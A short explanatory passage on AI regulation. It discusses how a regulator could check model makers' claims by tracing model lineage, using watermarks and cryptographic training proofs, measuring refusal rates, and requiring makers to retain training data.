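Tracing a model's history is another way to check what its maker claims. Researchers can compare the parameters of two models to determine whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues say a single comparison takes little computation, but mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. The methods also work less well on models that blend several parents. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model, can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as compression or further training.

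Makers could also prove cryptographically how they trained a model, without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues think this currently takes too much computation for models with billions of parameters. A perfect record of the training would show whether the maker had used harmful examples, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves.

A regulator can check facts much more reliably than it can judge indifference. It can measure how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests and how well it performs dangerous tasks, and check whether its label names the right original model. If a law relied on these facts, the regulator wouldn't need to decide which kind of model it was dealing with. For models with many users, the law could also require makers to keep their training data and earlier versions, so that investigators could compare them if someone got hurt.
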